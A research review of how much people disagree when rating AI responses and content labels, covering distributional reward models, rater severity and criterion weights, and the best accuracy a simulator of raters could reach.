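A reward model should be less sure about a pair of answers when people disagree about which is better, whatever the cause of the disagreement. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and evaluated them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. They measured the gap between the two answers' scores, regardless of which answer scored higher.

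A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's average scores put the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner. The gap was slightly smaller when raters diverged, at 1.22 points across all diverging pairs and 1.34 on those with strong preferences in both directions. It fell to 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie. The model's scores were therefore a better guide to which answers were similar than to which were divisive.

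Training a Bradley-Terry model on every rating instead of the majority answer made it less confident overall, but it still did not learn which pairs divide people. On MultiPref, the average probability it gave to the answer it scored higher fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where raters agreed, and from 66% to 58% on ties.

A single score per answer doesn't show how much people disagree. When two answers have equal scores, everyone may find them about equally good, or half of people may strongly prefer one and half the other.

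Zhang and colleagues proposed two kinds of distributional reward model, which predict a range of ratings for each answer instead of one score. Their Mean-Var model gives each answer an average score (μ) and a spread (σ). The difference between a rater's scores for answers A and B then follows a bell curve:

difference ~ Normal(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The second term is the variance. The correlation ρ is included because a rater who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other. In training, the researchers set ρ based on the share of raters who called the pair a tie.

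The model treats a difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. The area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of raters who give that verdict, and training brings these shares closer to the actual ones. The calculation below uses two imaginary pairs whose answers have the same average score. The pairs differ only in the standard deviation of the difference.

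| Standard deviation | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Strong preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 79% | 21% | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

A Bradley-Terry model would predict 50% for both pairs. The Mean-Var model can distinguish them if it can learn the spread from the text of the answers. The researchers flag pairs with similar averages and large spreads as likely to split raters.

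The other kind of distributional model works only with HelpSteer2's scores. It predicts what share of raters will give an answer each score from 1 to 5, then multiplies the shares for 1 and 5. The product is 0.09 if 30% of raters would give a 1 and 30% a 5, and zero if everyone would give a 3.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the models could find strongly divided pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen one that isn't divided. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Accuracy in the table is how often the model's preferred answer matched an individual rater's choice.

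| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority answers | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every rating | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier Mean-Var method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New Mean-Var method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-score model | Not applicable | Not applicable | 65.9% | 0.648 |

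The best distributional model on each dataset improves AUROC by about 0.16 over ordinary reward models, with little or no loss of accuracy. The earlier Mean-Var method learned only from which answer won. The new method also learns from ties and the strength of each preference, which suggests that these details help a model predict disagreement.

An AUROC of 0.648 still means the model ranks a divided pair below an undivided one about 35% of the time. The test sets are also small. If the 11% and 15% shares hold for them, each contains only 55 to 75 strongly divided pairs, which gives the AUROC figures a standard error of around 0.04. The distributional models probably do improve on ordinary reward models, but the differences among them may be due to chance.

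AI judges have a similar weakness. On MultiPref, a judge using a standard comparison prompt picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). It did a little better on HelpSteer2, where it picked a winner in 57.3% of pairs when annotators disagreed and 64.6% when they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then used the five-score model to look for divisive requests in WildBench, a benchmark where an AI judge grades chatbots on real users' requests. They read the 50 requests that the model rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. In six ambiguous cases, a chatbot asked the user for clarification, and it lost in five of them. The samples are tiny, but they show how even a weak detector can help people find faults in a benchmark.

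### Agreement on content labels

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), a study of hate speech, reports the highest agreement figures for content labels. It uses the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, where raters answer ten questions about each social media comment, most on a five-point scale. Alpha among human raters was 0.81 for whether a comment is respectful towards the group it discusses, 0.66 for whether it is hate speech, and 0.54 for whether it presents the group as inferior or superior. All three are higher than the kappas for MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

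Agreement on emotion labels varies widely between emotions. Demszky and colleagues measured kappa for each of the 27 emotions in GoEmotions by drawing two raters' labels at random for every comment. Kappa ranged from 0.095 for grief to 0.749 for gratitude, with an unweighted average of 0.29. People often thank each other explicitly but may express grief without naming it. Grief was also the rarest label, which makes its kappa unstable.

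For toxicity, *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.56 after three rounds of rater training, and cites 0.46, 0.51 and 0.64 for earlier datasets. The lowest figures come from *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), where 56 people judged tweets about the European refugee crisis. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 and was low whether or not participants had been given a definition of hate speech.

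| What raters judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, MultiPref | Weighted kappa | 0.27 |
| Preferred response, HelpSteer2, all ratings | Weighted kappa | 0.39 |
| Helpfulness score, HelpSteer2, first ratings | Weighted kappa | 0.47 |
| Respect, Measuring Hate Speech | Alpha | 0.81 |
| Hate speech, Measuring Hate Speech | Alpha | 0.66 |
| Toxicity, TRuST | Alpha | 0.56 |
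| Emotion, GoEmotions, average of 27 | Kappa | 0.29 |
| Hate speech, refugee tweets | Alpha | 0.18 to 0.29 |

The range of agreement for ratings of AI responses overlaps with the range for content labels. Raters agreed more about helpfulness in HelpSteer2 than about the average emotion in GoEmotions or about hate speech in the refugee tweets. Among hate speech datasets alone, agreement varies from about 0.2 to 0.66, so knowing that a judgment is a content label doesn't help much in predicting how much people will agree on it.

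### Close calls lower agreement

The choice of items can change agreement as much as the choice of task. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) had workers from one crowdworking platform rate the toxicity of two sets of texts, using the same definitions. Alpha was 0.36 for one set and 0.72 for the other.

Kumar and colleagues measured how agreement varies with a comment's toxicity. They used an automatic toxicity score to choose 80 comments from each tenth of its range, and five people rated each comment. Raters agreed 90% of the time on the comments with the lowest scores and 80% on those with the highest, but only about 65% on some of those in between. To get more contested comments, the researchers took half of their full dataset from the range of 0.5 to 0.8. In that dataset, 85% of comments produced some disagreement. This is more than twice MultiPref's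 39%, but it results from this selection and a much looser definition of disagreement.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has the opposite bias. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) describe building it to cover everything from calls for genocide to messages of support, and choosing fewer comments from the middle. Raters can easily tell the extremes apart, which raises alpha. The human alphas of 0.54 to 0.81 were also calculated from only 70 comments, although each comment had more than 200 ratings.

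Comparisons of chatbot answers often involve two competent attempts at the same request, so they resemble the middle of the toxicity range more than its ends. The story study found that readers agree less when the texts are close in quality. Its ratings, averaged across five readers, had an intraclass correlation of about 0.27, compared with 0.60 in an earlier study whose stories differed more. (This measure of reliability is 1 when all the variation in ratings comes from the stories rather than the readers.) If chatbots continue to improve and their answers become more alike, agreement on response ratings could fall even if the raters don't change.

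### Filtering raises agreement

Researchers can also raise agreement after collecting the data, by removing ratings that differ from the others. If three people rated each answer by flipping a coin instead of reading it, at least two of them would always match, so keeping the two most similar ratings for each answer would give perfect agreement (a kappa of 1).

When Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer2, raters' agreement on helpfulness, measured by kappa, was 0.465 at first. It rose to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and kept only the three most similar ratings of each answer. They then dropped the roughly 10% of samples where the remaining scores differed by more than 2 points, which raised kappa to 0.791. In total, they discarded about half of the ratings. Clearer guidelines may have made people agree more, but discarding the ratings that differed most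 would have raised kappa anyway.

Agreement on the direct comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference changed even more. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 for the raw ratings and 0.843 after they kept the three most similar ratings of each pair and dropped the pairs that were still disputed. Excluding pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. People therefore appear to agree less about AI responses than about hate speech (0.66) before this filtering, but more after it.

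Filtering out the most disputed items makes sense for training a reward model, since contested ratings can add noise to its training. But it also means that the public HelpSteer2 release understates how much people disagree, and that its ratings are easier for a simulator to predict than the full set of original ratings.

Kennedy, Bacon and their co-authors question whether raters need to agree. They argue that raters who differ in severity, a general tendency to score high or low, should give different answers to the same question. If so, low agreement may reflect predictable differences between raters that a simulator could learn.

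### The same raters on the same answers

HelpSteer2 allows a comparison that avoids many of these problems. Its raters scored each response on five qualities using the same scale, and the paper reports agreement on each quality with the same kind of kappa. Two of the qualities, verbosity and complexity, are close to content labels.

| Quality | Kappa, first ratings | Kappa, released data | Standard deviation of scores |
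|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 1.27 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.76 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.70 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.65 |

Raters agreed more about how helpful a response was than about how wordy or complex it was, even before any filtering. We would expect the opposite if people disagreed more about a response's value than about its properties.

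Part of the explanation is that helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 closely follow correctness scores, with a correlation of 0.94 in the released data. Raters can often check whether an answer is correct. Style could still cause many of the disagreements, because errors may decide most ratings, and length and format may matter when both answers are correct.

The wider spread of helpfulness scores also raises their kappa. Most responses get similar verbosity scores, so a one-point disagreement there lowers kappa more. The typical gap between two raters, calculated from the released figures, is a little under one point for both, so by that measure people disagree about equally over helpfulness and verbosity.

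## Which differences between raters can a model learn?

Some differences between raters are easy for a model to learn, some are hard, and some are impossible. If Dan scores almost everything low, a model can learn to expect low scores from him after a handful of ratings. It needs more data to learn that Dan values short answers, and no amount of data will let it predict when he misreads a question. When raters compare two answers instead of scoring each one, their general tendency to score high or low no longer matters, which removes the difference that is easiest to learn. This could help explain why ratings of AI responses are hard to predict, but the explanation still needs testing, and content labels also depend on what each rater cares about.

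### The parts of a score

A simple model of a rating is:

score = severity + weights × qualities + noise

With the qualities listed separately, this becomes:

score = s + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + e

- s is the rater's severity, which is positive for someone who tends to score high and negative for someone who tends to score low.
- q₁, q₂ and so on are the item's qualities, such as how correct or how brief an answer is.
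- w₁, w₂ and so on are the rater's criterion weights. If w₁ is 0.5, one more point of the first quality adds half a point to the score.
- e is noise, meaning anything that would change if the rater scored the item again, such as a slip or a bad mood.

An item's overall quality combines its individual qualities using the average rater's weights. Raters then disagree because some rate more harshly than others, because they weight the qualities differently from the average rater, or because of noise.

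A rater's severity is a single number. If noise typically moves a score by one point, the average of nine ratings gives the rater's severity to within about a third of a point, provided the simulator knows roughly how good the items were. A rater's weights are several numbers, and a simulator can learn them only from items whose qualities vary independently. If the longer answer is also the more correct one in nearly every pair, the simulator can't tell from a rater's choices which quality mattered. The simulator also has to work out which qualities to consider, and the causes of disagreement listed earlier, from length to technical level, suggest that there are many.

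The noise term is also a simplification. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates rater error from the effect of forcing people to choose one option when they would accept several.

### Severity cancels in a comparison

When a rater compares two answers, only the difference between their scores matters. Severity adds the same amount to both scores, so it disappears:

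score of A − score of B = weights × (qualities of A − qualities of B) + (noise in A − noise in B)

Suppose answer A scores 4 for correctness and 1 for brevity, while answer B scores 3 for both. All raters give correctness a weight of 1, but they give brevity different weights.

| | Brevity weight 0.2 | Brevity weight 0.5 | Brevity weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Score of B | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
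| Preferred answer | A | Tie | B |

Response A scores one point higher than B on correctness and two points lower on brevity, so a rater prefers A if their brevity weight is below 0.5 and B if it is above. A harsher rater with a brevity weight of 0.2 might take a point off both overall scores, giving A 3.2 and B 2.6, but would still prefer A by 0.6.

The effect of any quality that the two answers share also cancels when a rater compares them. A rater who dislikes poetry may give two poems low scores, but this doesn't affect which poem they prefer. Noise remains, because a rater can misjudge each answer separately.

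*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes the standard model of such choices, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each rater's own scores instead of one shared set. When a rater's scores for two answers differ by 0.6, the rater picks the one they prefer about 65% of the time. Two raters with brevity weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would then make different choices 54% of the time, while two raters who both have a weight of 0.2 would still do so 46% of the time. With this much noise, a simulator would need many choices from each person to distinguish differences in taste from chance.

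Differences in weights, unlike differences in severity, can also produce group preferences that no single score per answer can fit. Suppose three raters each care about a different quality. The first ranks three answers A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible.

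Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model that represents the answers in more detail loses less information but may encounter more of these cycles. In their experiments, which included joke ratings and chatbot comparisons, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

*MixDPO* (2026) allows raters to differ in a more limited way. It gives each rater a sensitivity to one shared reward, which is like multiplying all the weights by the same number. Doubling the weights of 1 and 0.2 in the example would double A's lead from 0.6 to 1.2, so the rater would choose A more reliably but would not switch to B. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead allows each rater to have separate weights. It uses response times to estimate the average weights across raters, since quick choices tend to indicate strong preferences.

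### Measuring severity in hate speech ratings

Rasch models, which come from psychological testing, separate a rater's severity from the thing being rated. Sachdeva and Boudol used this one for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side is the log of the odds that a rater chooses answer k over the answer one step less hateful, such as "strongly agree" over "agree". On the right, θ is how hateful the comment is and δ is how extreme the survey question is, so a question about genocide has a higher δ than one about disrespect. α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is how hard it is to move up to answer k. The sign is the reverse of the one above, so a rater with a high α is less likely to choose the more hateful answer.

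The model assumes that raters see the same degree of hatefulness in a comment and differ only in how readily they report it. It has no criterion weights. When raters have judged the same comments, the model can estimate who is stricter and correct the comments' scores for that difference.

Sachdeva and Boudol compared comment scores from a model fitted only to human ratings with scores from one fitted only to the ratings of nine language models. The language models ranked the comments much as people did, with a correlation of 0.916 across 5,990 comments, but they were more likely to call them hateful. On the human scale, all nine had a lower α than the median human rater, which means they tended to choose more hateful answers. GPT-5.4's α was −0.18 and GPT-OSS 120B's was −0.76, so GPT-OSS's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's.

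The high correlation is only weak evidence that raters have the same weights, because the corpus contains many extreme comments, which people with quite different weights would still rank in the same order.

Severity also depends on the prompt. When the researchers reversed the order of the survey questions, four of the nine language models became significantly less likely to choose hateful answers. GPT-OSS's odds of moving up a category fell by almost half. A correction for severity might therefore stop working if a developer changed the prompt.

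A single number for each rater's overall severity also doesn't capture all the differences between raters. Sachdeva and Boudol tested 90 combinations of language model and survey question, and in 30 of them the model's ratings differed significantly from what its overall severity predicted. All nine models were more likely than predicted to apply the general "hate speech" label, but mostly less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For example, about 65% of people said a comment that used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language was dehumanising, compared with 22% of the language models. Making the models stricter or more lenient overall would not fix both kinds of error.

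### Learning severity from response ratings

PRISM participants scored chatbot answers on a slider, so their severity is still in the data. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a reward model on everyone's choices together and then fitted a straight line for each of 1,394 people:

predicted score = offset + slope × reward

The offset is the person's severity. The slope measures how much their score changes when the reward changes, much like the sensitivity in MixDPO. The slope cannot show that someone cares more about brevity and less about correctness than other people do.

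A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so PEBS moves each person's offset and slope towards the average:

estimate = ω × the person's own value + (1 − ω) × the average

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values between people, and V is the variance of the error in this person's value. For offsets on PRISM, τ² is about 116, and individual scores have a standard deviation of about 23.5 points around the prediction on the 100-point scale. If we ignore the slope, five ratings give a V of about 110, so the estimate falls roughly halfway between the person's own value and the average. With 20 ratings, the person's own value gets about 81% of the weight.

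| Method | Error on new ratings, in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS reduces the error by 8.58% compared with using one line for everyone. Adjusting only the offset reduces it by 7.46% and adjusting only the slope by 0.74%, so most of the improvement comes from learning how severely each person rates. The offset helps even if the reward scores are shuffled, because knowing that a person tends to give low scores helps predict their ratings without any information about the answer.

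The results also suggest that a model can learn a rater's severity from few ratings. PEBS does better than the shared line once it has five ratings per person, while separate lines without the adjustment need 20 to match the shared line. Demographic information is a poor substitute for a person's own ratings. Of six characteristics, including age and politics, only gender was significantly related to the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

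But PEBS does not improve predictions of which answer a person will prefer. Accuracy on pairs is 68.34% with or without it. This follows from the mathematics, since an upward-sloping line never changes which of two answers scores higher. (One person's fitted slope was slightly negative, which made no difference to the measured accuracy.)

Most of the error in predicting scores also remains. An 8.58% reduction in typical error reduces squared error by about 16%. The remaining error comes from noise, differences in weights and the reward model's own mistakes, and the experiment can't separate these.

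Some of the apparent severity may not be a trait of the rater either. Kirk and colleagues list only about 40 PRISM responses that more than one participant scored, so it is hard to tell whether someone who gave low scores was strict or received poor answers. PEBS has only an imperfect reward model to separate the two. When Raj tested PEBS on a conversation from each person that was left out of the fitting, the improvement fell to 5.88%, so part of what PEBS learns seems to be specific to a conversation.

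Raj also applied PEBS to PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated harm on a scale from 0 to 100. These ratings are closer to content labels, and PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%, about as much as on PRISM. This suggests that when people give scores, a rater's offset and slope are similarly useful for predicting both kinds of judgment. The comparison is not exact, because adjusting only the offset or only the slope made predictions worse on PluriHarms.

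On MultiPref, where raters compare two answers, the improvement was only 0.47%. Raj attributes this to MultiPref's ordered categories, which do not fit the bell curve that PEBS assumes. Another reason could be that comparisons don't reflect how severe a rater is.

### How large is each part?

It is easier to measure the parts directly when every rater scores every item. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), eight language models wrote emoji summaries of 290 sentences, and three Bangla speakers each rated every summary from 1 to 5 for how well it captured the sentence's emotion. The shares below leave out the average differences between the models, which were tiny.

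| Source of variation in scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Rater's severity | 29.1% |
| Sentence | 7.3% |
| Rater's reaction to a particular sentence | 22.9% |
| Differences between models that depend on the rater or sentence | 8.1% |
| Everything else | 32.6% |

If the raters had compared two summaries of the same sentence, the first three sources, which make up 59% of the variation, would have cancelled out. About four fifths of the remaining variation would be "everything else", which combines noise with each rater's taste for particular summaries. To separate the two, the raters would have to score the same summaries again.

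The raters clearly weighted length differently, and they also differed on emojis. Each extra emoji raised one rater's score by about a third of a point and another's by less than a tenth, and had no clear effect on the third rater's. These differences changed how the eight models ranked. Claude 3 Haiku came third when all three raters counted, but first or last depending on which rater the researchers left out.

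Three people are too few to show how much raters in general differ in severity, and emoji summaries are an unusual kind of AI response. But the study shows that much of the variation in scores can be irrelevant to choosing between two responses.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* estimated how much weight each of its seven readers gave to five qualities when comparing stories. It fitted a separate model for each reader, which predicted the story they preferred overall from their choices on the five qualities. Two readers relied relatively heavily on how engaging and authentic the stories were, while two others gave fairly high weights to most qualities. The estimates are rough because each reader made only 60 overall choices.

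Two readers picked the same story overall only 51.9% of the time on average, but all seven agreed on some pairs where one story was clearly better. Readers who weighted the same qualities differently would produce this pattern, because they would all prefer a story that was better in every way. But readers agreed on which story was more authentic only 52.5% of the time, so they also judged the qualities themselves differently, which the formula doesn't account for. A simulator of these readers would have to learn how each of them perceives authenticity as well as how much each of them values it.

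### Content labels involve weights too

To decide whether a post is hateful, a rater has to weigh its words, the group they target, the context and the writer's apparent intent. If raters differed only in severity, a stricter rater would flag everything a more lenient one does, apart from noise. But severity alone couldn't explain their choices if Ada flagged a slur used as a joke and accepted a polite argument for expelling a religious minority, while Ben did the opposite.

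*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) looked for such patterns in four datasets of harmful language. The researchers used statistical models with a separate severity for each rater to test whether a rater's characteristics changed how features of the text affected the rating. In Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, hateful words raised the scores given by older raters more than those given by younger ones. In a dataset of toxicity ratings from several countries, about 40% of the effects that passed the researchers' threshold combined a characteristic of the rater with particular kinds of words. For example, women tended to give higher scores to comments with slurs related to prostitution.

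These patterns may not apply to new raters. When Maurer and colleagues split the raters of the toxicity data into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

Other studies link differences between raters to the target group and to personality. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), raters labelled more posts about a social group as hate speech when they saw that group as competent. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that patterns in people's answers to questions about hateful content varied with age and personality. Sachdeva and Boudol found similar effects in language models. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than each model's overall severity predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily.

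The effects of rater characteristics can be small. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) tested whether the link between a comment's meaning and its hate speech score depends on the rater's race. The link did differ by race, but the difference explained only 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for the comment's meaning and for average differences between racial groups. Separate weights for each rater could matter much more, since people of the same race may care about different things, but Maurer and colleagues did not estimate them because the computation was not feasible.

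None of these studies measures severity, weights and noise separately for both content labels and response ratings. A study could do so by having the same people score and compare both social media posts and chatbot answers, then repeat some of the judgments later. If differences in weights explain why response ratings are harder to predict, those differences should account for more of the variation in comparisons of chatbot answers than in comparisons of posts.

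## How accurate could a perfect simulator be?

Even a perfect simulator would make mistakes, because people don't always give the same answer twice. The most direct evidence for choices between two AI responses comes from a small test in which people repeated 68% of their own choices. At that rate, the highest accuracy any simulator could reach is between 68% and 80%. The few estimates of this limit for content labels fall in a similar range, so there is no good evidence yet that raters are less consistent about AI responses than about other texts.

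### From repeated answers to a ceiling

Suppose Dan compares the two necklace answers on many occasions, forgetting his earlier choices each time, and picks the short one 80% of the time. A simulator with complete information about Dan should always predict the short answer, and it will be right 80% of the time. It can't do better, because nothing indicates when Dan will pick the long one.

Raters rarely judge the same item more than twice, so researchers have to work backwards from how often two answers match. Let m be how often a rater makes their usual choice on an item, which is at least 0.5 when there are two options. Two answers match if both are the usual choice (probability m²) or if neither is (probability (1 − m)²):

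match rate = m² + (1 − m)²

For Dan this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Doubling the match rate and subtracting 1 gives (2m − 1)², so:

m = (1 + √(2 × match rate − 1)) / 2

A match rate of 0.68 gives an m of 0.8, which is the simulator's best possible accuracy on that item.

A real dataset mixes items on which raters are more and less consistent, and researchers usually know only the average match rate, a. Sets of items with the same average can have different ceilings:

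| Imaginary set of items | Match rate | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual choice 80% of the time on every item | 68% | 80% |
| Usual choice 90% of the time on half of the items, 64% on the other half | 68% | 77% |
| Same choice every time on 36% of items, coin flips on the rest | 68% | 68% |

The ceiling always lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

The ceiling can't be lower than a, because a rater's usual choice predicts their next answer at least as well as any one of their past answers does. In symbols, 1 − m is never larger than m, so m² + (1 − m)² is at most m² + m(1 − m), which equals m. The two sides are equal only when the rater is certain or equally likely to give either answer, so the ceiling equals a when this is true of every item.

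For a given average match rate, the best possible accuracy is highest when the rater is equally consistent on every item. Raising an item's match rate from 50% to 68% raises the best possible accuracy on it by 30 points, but raising it from 68% to 100% adds only 20 more. When match rates vary across items, those below the average therefore lose more accuracy in total than those above it gain.

A simulator that copied Dan exactly, inconsistency included, would match him only 68% of the time. Always predicting his usual choice would match him more often. Inconsistency also makes AI judges less accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on the same items. The most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of chatbot comparisons. In a separate test of spotting factual errors in summaries, taking the majority verdict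 of the three runs raised the judges' accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

### The room for personalisation

The same formula works when the two answers come from different raters. Then m is the share of raters who give the most common answer, and the result is the accuracy ceiling for a simulator that doesn't know who is rating. The difference between this ceiling and the one for a known rater is the most accuracy that personalisation could add.

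| Imaginary pair of answers | Two raters match | Ceiling, rater unknown | Same rater matches | Ceiling, rater known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half favour each answer and pick it 80% of the time | 50% | 50% | 68% | 80% |
| Half favour each answer and always pick it | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Two random raters agree half the time in all three cases, but knowing who the rater is could raise accuracy by 0, 30 or 50 percentage points, depending on the case. Disagreement between raters therefore can't show how much personalisation would help unless some raters also answer the same questions twice.

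In the story study described earlier, two readers picked the same story 51.9% of the time. If the readers are typical, the maximum accuracy for a simulator that isn't given the reader's identity is between 52% and 60%. With the reader's identity, the maximum could be close to that range or close to 100%, depending on how consistent each reader is.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the two responses swapped. This gave 24 repeated ratings for each of overall similarity, meaning and form.

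| Rating | Same rater, identical score | Same rater, within one point | Different raters, within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78.1% |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 81.5% |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84.1% |

People agreed with themselves more than with each other, so some of their disagreement came from stable differences that a simulator could learn. The sample is small, and the true rate at which people repeated their own score to within one point could be as low as 88%, but that is still higher than the rate between different raters. The raters described the texts rather than judging which was better, so these ratings are closer to content labels than to response ratings.

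### A test with people's own chat histories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people prefer chatbot answers that use personal information, and had some participants repeat their choices. Each participant ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to produce a personal profile and a list of recent questions, then added events from the past month. For each question, the researchers retrieved nine of these "memories". GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote one response with the memories and one without.

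For each person, an AI model selected the 15 pairs of responses in which the memories made the most difference. Participants either chose the response they would rather receive and said whether it was much or slightly better, or rated the two about the same. One person asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. The response with memories suggested starting around noon, when the person is usually most productive. The person strongly preferred the other response, which offered a general plan and asked for more details.

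After removing unreliable work, the researchers had 821 judgments from 87 people, including 148 ties. When the models had ordinary instructions to use memories where relevant, people preferred the response with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9% of the time. When the instructions encouraged the models to use memories whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

Ten people came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. The ceilings in the table come from the formula above.

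| First choice | Same response preferred again | Match rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 59% to 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 74% to 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 68% to 80% |

Because people were so inconsistent about slight preferences, the researchers tested simulators only on the 291 strong ones.

| Simulator | Accuracy on strong preferences |
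|---|---|
| Always choosing the response without memories | 55.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (a reward model), given the memories | 52.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, not given the memories | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2 as an AI judge | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 as an AI judge, with a list of criteria | 59.6% |
| The researchers' own model | 72.8% |

To build their own model, the researchers had a language model suggest criteria that might explain people's choices, based on examples of those choices. One run produced twelve criteria, including length, number of headings and whether a response made unjustified assumptions about the user. The researchers then fitted a simple statistical model with one weight for each criterion, shared across all people, and tested it on people whose choices it had not seen.

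Length and headings had the largest weights, and people tended to prefer the response with more of each. Without the criteria concerned with memory, accuracy was only 67.0%. The AI judge already had the memories and, in one version, a list of criteria. Its mistakes tended to favor the response with memories, which it chose 67.2% of the time when the researchers combined its verdicts from both presentation orders, compared with 45.0% for participants.

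A perfect simulator would score at least 73.9%, the rate of test-retest agreement. If people were about equally consistent on every pair, it would score 85%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% as approaching test-retest agreement, but that score is 12 points below 85%.

The 55% baseline also makes the model look better than it should. People usually preferred Gemini's responses without memories (96 of 136 pairs) and Claude's with them (34 of 45), while preferences for GPT-5.2's were split nearly evenly. A simulator that always picked the version people usually preferred from each chatbot, using no other information, would be right about 64% of the time. The model doesn't receive the chatbot's name, but the responses' length and headings could reveal some of the same information.

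The study can't show how much personalisation would add. Each pair of responses answered one person's question using that person's memories, so nobody else rated it, and there is no measure of how often raters agree to compare with the 68%.

### How reliable is the 68%?

The estimate comes from so few choices that the true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. For strong preferences, the range is 61% to 87%, so the ceiling could be as low as 61% or as high as 93%. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the choices come from only ten people and some people are more consistent than others.

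The formula also assumes that both answers are equally reliable, which is doubtful for the strong preferences. The researchers selected these by the strength of the first answer, so the second could be a slight preference or a tie. If people's strong choices followed their usual preference 95% of the time and their second choices did so 77% of the time, the two would match 74% of the time. A perfect simulator could then predict the strong choices with 95% accuracy, compared with the 85% that the formula gives.

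People may still remember what they chose after three days, which would raise the match rate. Their preferences may also have changed, which would lower it.

Ties cause another problem, since the researchers counted a tie on the second occasion as a mismatch. If 8 of the 24 mismatches were ties, people who picked a side both times would have matched 76% of the time, which gives a ceiling between 76% and 86%.

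It is possible to treat a tie as a third answer. With k possible answers, the ceiling is still at least a, and its upper end becomes:

(1 + √((k − 1)(ka − 1))) / k

In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared AI-generated research ideas and could declare a tie. Two people gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time and preferred opposite ideas only 10% of the time. In the other 46% of comparisons, one of them saw a tie and the other didn't. With three possible verdicts, 44% agreement puts the accuracy ceiling for predicting an unknown rater between 44% and 60%. The same people would look far more predictable if ties didn't count as disagreement, because their agreement rate would be about 90%.

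Two AI judges in that study agreed exactly with the human verdicts 64% and 65% of the time, more often than the people agreed with each other. This is possible because agreement between raters is not an upper limit on a simulator's accuracy. The judges also scored slightly above the calculated ceiling, but the human agreement rate is uncertain, with a range of 30% to 58%, so they probably didn't exceed the true ceiling.

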